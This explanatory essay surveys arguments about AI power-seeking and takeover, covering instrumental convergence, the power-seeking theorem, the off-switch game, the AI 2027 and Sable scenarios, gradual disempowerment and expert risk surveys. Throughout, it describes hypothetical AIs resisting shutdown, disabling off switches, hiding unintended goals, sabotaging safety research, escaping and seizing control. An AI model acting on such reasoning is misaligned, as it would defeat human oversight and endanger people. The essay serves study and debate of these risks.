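Warwick expected selection to give machines a will to survive, because the ones that resisted shutdown would stay on. Most later writers use a shorter argument that doesn't depend on selection or a will to survive. A machine will usually do its job better, whatever the job is, if it keeps running, has plenty of resources and isn't given a different job. A machine that is good at finding means to an end may therefore pursue all three, even if nobody told it to. Researchers call these instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other aim.

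A chess program seeks a win only in the sense that it picks the moves it calculates are most likely to produce one. "Seek" and "goal" have only that meaning here.

### The chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He predicted that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. In a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. He argued that it would resist being unplugged, because playing no more chess is one of the worst outcomes by its own measure. It would also break into other computers, copy itself and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

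Omohundro argued that a machine able to improve itself would try to keep the same goal. Making its software more efficient would benefit it from then on, but if it changed its goal by mistake, every later version would pursue the wrong one. It therefore has reason to write the goal down clearly and guard it. It also has reason to remove contradictions from its preferences. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and never end up better off. Omohundro thought that a machine that kept removing such faults would end up maximising expected utility. For each action, it would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest total.

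In an early objection, *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of chess moves it searches. More computing power would make it search that space better, but would never lead it to consider that it could be unplugged. This is correct about chess programs like Deep Blue. The objection is much less reassuring about the AI agents of 2026, which can run commands on computers and send messages, because those actions can affect whether the agent keeps running.

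Nick Bostrom made the argument more general and more careful in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed five such things and gave exceptions to each.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not |
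|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can go on working towards its goal | A copy with the same goal would do as well |
| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will still work for that goal | Others will only deal with an agent that visibly adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
| Becoming more intelligent | It makes better decisions | Good advice is available, or thinking costs more than it gains |
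| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | Development costs more than the technology is worth to it |
| More resources | Nearly every project uses matter and energy | Rivals already hold them, or it cannot yet put them to use |

A machine with a limited goal may still use resources without limit. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check is less useful than the last, but if the machine has no more useful task and loses nothing by using resources, it never has a reason to stop.

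He also warned against trusting good behaviour that is only a means to another goal. A machine that cares only about calculating digits of pi might cooperate with people for years because they supply its electricity, but it would stop once it expected to calculate more digits without them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further and wrote that existential catastrophe was the default outcome of creating superintelligence.

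Philosophers have since questioned individual items on the list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Roughly, an agent that has dropped a goal is not irrational for failing to pursue it, because it no longer has that goal. Even if this is right, a machine could still resist an engineer who wants to correct its goal. It would decide whether to cooperate before the change, while it still has the old goal and can predict that the change would make that goal harder to achieve.

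### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker accusing people who fear machines of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He sees intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the biological case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that machines have no survival instinct because they did not evolve. Primates fought for rank and intelligence helped them win, so people associate intelligence with dominance, but in their view it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in groups without clear hierarchies.

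Pinker's premise is almost the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Both think that intelligence does not give a machine its goals. Pinker concludes that a machine would have no reason to take over, while Bostrom concludes that it might have any goal at all, and that most goals would give it some reason to take over.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in Scientific American in 2016 that a machine could resist being switched off even if nobody had built in a wish to survive. A robot told only to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, and perhaps to kill anyone who might interfere.

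*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public thread from 2019 in which Russell, LeCun and Zador argued about this question. Russell described a toy problem in which a robot is rewarded only for coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the risk that the human would switch it off. Zador objected that killing people is dangerous in the real world because they retaliate. He added that a robot powerful enough to have nothing to fear could just put an impenetrable force field around the switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent.

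Russell's toy example shows that a machine can behave dangerously without having a dangerous instinct. It is weak evidence about actual robots, because he gave the robot in the example a single reward and a button it could press without penalty.

LeCun gave five replies. He argued that the robot's interest in survival ends once it delivers the coffee, and that only a very stupid engineer would leave safeguards out of the objective. He added that people can create new safeguards when something unforeseen goes wrong, and that machines are physically vulnerable. Finally, he argued that a second machine built solely to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bostrom's paperclip counter casts some doubt on the first reply, and the last has become less convincing because general-purpose models have displaced many specialised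 programs in language and coding.

The replies about safeguards are stronger. LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he took as evidence that people notice a bad objective and replace it. Russell answered that one of the world's most powerful companies had still given a system with billions of users the wrong objective in the first place, and that it was fortunate Facebook could reset it. A recommendation system can't prevent its owners from changing its objective, so the example can't show what would happen with a machine that could. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not.

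### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making choices. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields a higher discounted total reward.

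They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they take many possible reward functions, work out the best total an agent could earn from that state under each one, and average the results:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V is the best obtainable total, R is the reward for the agent's current state, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R removes what the agent gets just for being where it is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

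A small example shows how the result works. Suppose a machine can either shut down, which leads permanently to one outcome, or stay on and then settle permanently into any of three others. If the values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best 99 times in a hundred. Staying on also scores higher on the measure of power. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, while the state that leads to the three other outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

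The theorem works by counting and doesn't need random draws. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest value falls on an outcome that requires staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this count. If the final outcomes of one choice include a relabelled copy of the final outcomes of another, the first choice is optimal for at least as many of the reassignments as the second, and for more if it also offers something extra worth having. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to one frozen screen and staying alive leads to thousands of possible situations, so most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

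The version about shutdown assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over the very long run. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, the tendency can disappear, because when values are random the next state is equally likely to be good in any direction. The proofs cover only optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others.

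### From the theorem to a trained system

AI designers don't shuffle values among outcomes; as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, they usually try to specify a good reward function. If an engineer manages to give the highest value to shutting down on request, the machine shuts down, regardless of the 18 assignments under which it would have stayed on. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its reward function perfectly. In training, however, the reward is a signal that a computer uses to adjust the model's numbers, and the finished model need not maximise that signal or anything else.

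The philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* raises a more awkward problem. It replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of linked states that the machine can never leave and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either engineers have an easy way to make machines harmless, or a sensible machine would treat counting sheep as much the same as being off, and the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, which is surely the better one. But then the number of states in the shutdown example is no more informative, since it also depends on how somebody chose to divide the world into states.

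Thorstad also thinks that we can't infer much about a well-taught agent from the number of bad options it has. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, but having these extra options doesn't make him any more likely to harm her. The comparison works if training shapes a machine's values about as reliably as upbringing shaped his, which people who worry about AI doubt.

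In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory, rather than Turner's model, to work out what an agent with random basic desires would tend to choose. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and towards keeping its options open. But a tendency to keep options open does not amount to a plan to subdue humanity. Thorstad reports Gallow's point that disempowering people might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

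*The Veto Variable* answered Gallow in September 2026. It starts from premises about an agent that persists over time, rather than from random desires, and derives that people's ability to override a machine is a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal is. But it concedes that this gives only the direction of the incentive, not its size, so it cannot predict what a machine will do.

Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Neither Bostrom's list nor Turner's theorem shows that machines would want power so much, and care about people so little, that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it, and the argument that instrumental goals lead to catastrophe depends on that claim.

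In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the claim predicts much. We often can't say which of two options brings more power unless we know what the agent wants. A billion dollars and a seat in the Senate, for example, are useful for different things. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would be useful for almost anything. If Tarsney is right, the argument from instrumental goals is a poor guide to today's systems and a better one to the much more powerful machines that people fear, which nobody can test yet.

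### What training leaves open

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers cannot reliably choose a system's goals. They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a model's billions of numbers, but they cannot tell from those numbers what the finished model will pursue. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Those goals may lead to very different behaviour in situations that training did not include.

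Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex rather than people who care about passing on genes. Pursuing those pleasures generally helped people pass on their genes until they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly odd preferences, loosely related to its training, and to find ways of satisfying them that have no place for people.

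The analogy is suggestive but imperfect, because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, find a fault and train it again. They also have far more control over what it learns from. Still, an experiment that Thorstad describes shows the same effect on a tiny scale. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. During training, pursuing keys worked as well as pursuing open chests. When they moved the agent to a place with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

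Thorstad accepts that such things happen but doubts that they grow into catastrophes. A machine that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not worth worrying about. He writes that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that a model trained on text from nearly every field of knowledge is less likely to pick up such a crude goal. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with that aim, and asked whether it would do the same. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

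The answer shows that a model can know what people object to. This counts against the old idea of a machine that follows an order literally because it doesn't grasp what the speaker meant. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to understand human morality but doubt that training would make it care. A model may also act differently as an agent with a task to finish than its answers to a philosopher suggest, and researchers have since examined this in real systems. Broad training also has a gap that is hard to close, because developers can't give a system a real chance to take control and see what it does. They can stage one, but then the result depends on whether the system can tell that it is staged.

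### A machine that defers

Russell's remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out his three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is how people behave. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and a fourth author use a simple game to work out what this implies for shutdown. A robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

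Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the human to decide, and she knows what the action is worth, she allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot designed to help her therefore does best by leaving her able to switch it off. It does this because her decision is evidence of what she wants, not because it has an instinct to obey.

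The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. It can turn into a loss if the human makes mistakes, as it does in the same example when she presses the wrong button 5 percent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts at once | Waits, human never errs | Waits, human errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
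| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

The robot should wait even for the fallible human if it is 60 or 90 percent confident that the action is good, but should ignore her if it is 99 percent confident. In this example, a robot that thinks the action is probably good defers only if the human is wrong less often than it expects to be. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and it ignores one who makes mistakes.

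People would sometimes want a machine to stop its user from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But adults might look like toddlers to a superintelligence. It would have good reason to think that people often misjudge its plans, and if it were also sure of what they wanted, it would override them for their own good.

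Designers could make the robot less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, though easier to correct. The loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. A company competing for customers would be tempted to remove some of the doubt. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her. If it could learn this in some other way, it might do better to disable its off switch first, find out, and then decide for itself.

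The game assumes that the designers have already given the robot the aim of serving the human's preferences, and this is the hardest assumption to meet. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers can't reliably train a system to have the goal they intend, then developers can't reliably train it to have this aim either. A robot with a different aim could be just as unsure about the human's preferences but would have no reason to ask about them.

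## How might machines gain control, and how likely do people think it is?

A machine with the wrong aim can do only limited harm unless it also has some way of taking control and keeping it. Two recent stories describe a takeover in detail, and Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control even if nobody seizes it. None of these writers expects events to unfold as described. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote one of the stories, explains in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people definite claims to examine.

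A detailed story about how machines gain control can be unlikely even if each step is likely. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened, has only an 11 percent chance of coming true as told. The ending may be more likely than that, because other routes could lead to it, so it helps to ask which steps the ending doesn't require.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a mostly month-by-month scenario. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models Agent-1 to Agent-5, with a Chinese rival a few months behind.

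| Date in the story | What happens | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to March 2027 | OpenBrain's models speed up its research, and Agent-3 codes better than any human | Extensions of present methods can automate coding |
| June to September 2027 | Research on algorithms runs 10 and then 50 times as fast as people alone could manage | Shortages of computing power do not stop the speed-up |
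| September 2027 | Agent-4 has aims its makers did not intend, and hides them | Training rewards the appearance of honesty, and tests cannot tell the difference |
| October 2027 | A memo about the danger leaks, and an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4 | Fear of China outweighs an unproven warning |
| November and December 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice | A machine can align its successor, and nobody catches it |
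| 2028 and 2029 | Both countries let AI run weapons programmes and robot factories, and the two sides' systems make a deal | Robots can build robots quickly, and rival machines prefer each other to people |
| 2030 | The machines kill almost everyone with biological weapons | They no longer need human labour |

The committee's vote is the turning point, and Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The evidence before the committee is suggestive but inconclusive. When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been using part of its ability to quietly sabotage the work. Detectors trained to recognise thoughts of deception keep going off, but they also give false alarms.

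A treaty could change the course of the story soon after the vote. China is behind and frightened, so it offers large concessions in exchange for a joint pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. The two countries reach an agreement in 2029, but their AI systems have designed it to serve the AIs' own interests.

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours and gives excellent advice rather than using magical powers of persuasion. They think the plot would still work if it were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario makes a bigger assumption when Agent-4 passes its aims on to Agent-5, a task at which people have just failed. They argue that Agent-4 can succeed because it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, and because it gives Agent-5 one simple goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4.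 That could be enough, but nobody has evidence either way.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague compared the early part of the scenario with events and judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Their political predictions were less accurate. They had China merging its AI projects into one by mid-2026, which had not happened, and they said their biggest error was about public attention to AI. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021, was similarly very accurate about the technology and mostly wrong about its social effects. From October 2027 the scenario depends on the decisions of committees, presidents and voters, so that half is less trustworthy.

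The forecasts behind the scenario have moved in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post by AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, reports that Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 when the scenario was published and about 2030 by November 2025. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The mechanism in the story doesn't depend on the year 2027, though a later date would give people more time to prepare. In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, on the view that people can slow its arrival but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

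### How fast could AI improve itself?

AI advances quickly in *AI 2027* mostly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. The scenario measures this with a multiplier, which is 1.5 if a company achieves as much in a week of research with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues take to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows no faster than before. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes total progress only about five times as fast (half of 10 plus half of 1 is 5.5).

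The slowest part of the research also limits the pace. Suppose a project takes four days of coding and six days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI cuts the coding time to nothing, the project still takes six days, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but for the same reason they make its research only four times as fast.

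Returns also diminish. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, progress 100 times as fast would halve it every 3.65 days. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect perhaps five to ten such halvings before progress hits a limit that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years. That is still up to a decade of progress in about five weeks. Their 2026 revision adds that training time also slows progress, because an improved algorithm helps only after somebody has trained a model with it.

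The revision also includes a simple way to forecast when AI could take over all coding. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of about 20. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. That is about 21 months from the summer of 2026, which puts full automation in spring 2028.

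The date depends heavily on the starting figure. The research organisation METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though it suspects its method underestimated it. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to 2030. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 4 on average, which brings the date forward to 2027, but people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. It adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided, and that such self-improvement is not inevitable. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still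 had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true, because AI can do much of the work without speeding up the whole process if people or computing power remain the bottleneck. If they conflict, the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on an index that the company tracks over time.

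Informed people's forecasts for AI still differ by a decade or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position largely because of AI's advances in mathematics. Mathematics may be unusually easy for AI, since a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing an idea about training can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full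 automation was 2040.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a story that depends much less on self-improvement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable and gives it a large batch of mathematics problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers rather than in English, so Galvanic's staff can't simply read its reasoning. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's notes for a video of the story, lists this among the features that today's best models lack. Sable's training accidentally gives it odd preferences, which it hides. It gets a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and then releases an engineered disease that spreads in waves. People give it more and more computing power because they need it to find treatments. It becomes superintelligent only near the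 end, when nobody can stop it.

For this to work, Sable's preferences have to survive further training, the stolen copy has to find enough chips to run on without anyone noticing, and a laboratory has to make the disease. People who have AI of similar ability must also fail at every stage to stop it. Getting money is probably the easiest part. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that an AI model asked its audience on the social network X for funds to rent a server, and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

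On the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* places the point of no return at the moment when Galvanic carries on despite warning signs. According to the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable relatively unintelligent for as long as they could. They think even a machine about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would win, because it could copy itself immediately, think faster and never rest.

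They don't claim to know how it would win. They compare it to Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human although nobody can predict its moves. But chess players start with equal forces. Even an excellent program loses a slow game to a grandmaster if it starts without its queen, and a newly escaped model would start with no land, no army and no legal income. The real dispute is about how large a handicap intelligence can overcome, which the chess comparison cannot settle.

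*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the book for offering parables and a long piece of fiction instead of evidence. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes the Sable story as proof. But Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the book presents the plot only as an example, and the story has a more modest use for readers who can't see how a program without a body could hurt anybody.

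### Losing control without a fight

Kulveit and colleagues argue that machines could gain control without any AI escaping or secretly planning it. People keep economies, states and cultures working in their interests partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy. The researchers argue that these choices would have much less influence once those systems no longer needed human work and thought.

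Proponents of the argument cite states that live on oil as the nearest real example. A government that gets its money from oil rather than from taxes on wages has less need to educate its citizens or listen to them, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position, and could also use machines as police. Norway complicates the comparison because it has a great deal of oil and remains a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its economy still depends on its people's work.

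Humans could lose control of culture in the same way. A belief that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. Once machines can write, spread and act on ideas by themselves, a belief could thrive without any healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems would not reliably correct each other. If the state taxed the machines and supported everyone, as Moravec proposed, people would depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them. Companies growing rich from AI would also spend some of the money on shaping law and opinion, much as tobacco companies did for decades.

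This account also depends on three demanding conditions. AI has to replace people in nearly all work, since a state that still needs a tenth of its workers still has to bargain with them. Competition between countries, as well as between firms, has to be stronger than law and custom. And people have to let this happen while they can still stop it.

The early signs of machines gaining control could look good. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. Rising wages therefore fit both their theory and the view that nothing is wrong, which makes the theory harder to test. They suggest tracking more informative measures, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. If those measures stayed low while AI became very capable, that would count against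 the theory.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did and to spread about as unevenly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they restate their argument that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, and that people can intervene at many steps in between.

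In a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from invention to widespread use into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies use it to make products, such as an editor that writes code. Individuals learn to use the products, and then organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can move only so fast, and a more capable model doesn't remove the limits on the later stages. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment has existed for a long time.

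Narayanan and Kapoor think people who see rapid adoption of AI are using the wrong measure. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Most American doctors use AI, but many use it to transcribe notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

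In their other main argument, they break intelligence down into capability and power, and deny that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that a system has only as much of it as people allow. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They also think people can control a system without first giving it the right aims, by limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does, and that this doesn't look especially hard.

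They made a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits accuracy and good forecasters are already close to that limit. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), from the forecasting site Metaculus, found a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best programs. The prediction has held so far, but the programs have caught up since the spring of 2025, when the professionals were well ahead.

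The AI Futures Project disputed six of their claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that control is sufficient. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a forum post, argues that a technology can be unlike earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually. That seems right, and it matters for all three accounts. Gradual disempowerment is compatible with slow diffusion because it happens as organisations adopt AI one after another. Agent-5 does most of its work inside one company and one government, and Sable's actions don't depend on anyone adopting it.

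Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not their view of danger. They replied in May 2026, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay, that the two arguments are separate. They agreed that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. They rely on resilience against misuse, which means spreading defences across society instead of trying to keep dangerous AI out of everyone's hands. An escaped model wouldn't have to wait for adoption either, so their argument about takeover rests mostly on control.

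Self-improvement is the other weak point in their argument. They say it would not produce superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' design. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also recognise that AI agents have improved considerably. In another post from May 2026, they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916, since the prompt was thousands of lines long. But they still counted the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

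### What the surveys found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers on these questions. In autumn 2023 the team wrote to people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (about 15 percent) replied. Randomly chosen groups of respondents answered differently worded questions about catastrophe.

| Chance that respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
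|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Losing control of AI, in the second row, is only one way in which AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each question, but naming a particular cause evidently made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date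 was 2116.

Other ways of asking the question can change the estimates much more. The economist Ezra Karger has described a test in which members of the public, asked directly, gave human extinction by 2100 a median chance of 5 percent. The median fell to well under one in a million when people were shown the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, before they answered. Most people have little feel for small probabilities, and an answer of 5 percent may often mean only that they find extinction unlikely but worrying.

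Another difficulty is that only 15 percent of the people Grace's team contacted responded. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. Taking the lower figure, the true share among everyone contacted could in principle be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't answer. The extremes are very unlikely, but people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone an expert on takeover. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21 percent of 111 AI experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that Bostrom named.

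*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) compared the forecasts of 80 experts with those of 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on questions about the near future. In a tournament that ran for several months in 2022, participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and about 2 percent. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Self-selection affected this group as well, since about two in five of the experts, compared with about one in ten superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger.

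A 2025 follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, casts doubt on whether the superforecasters' record is a good reason to prefer their numbers on AI. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. Across all the questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

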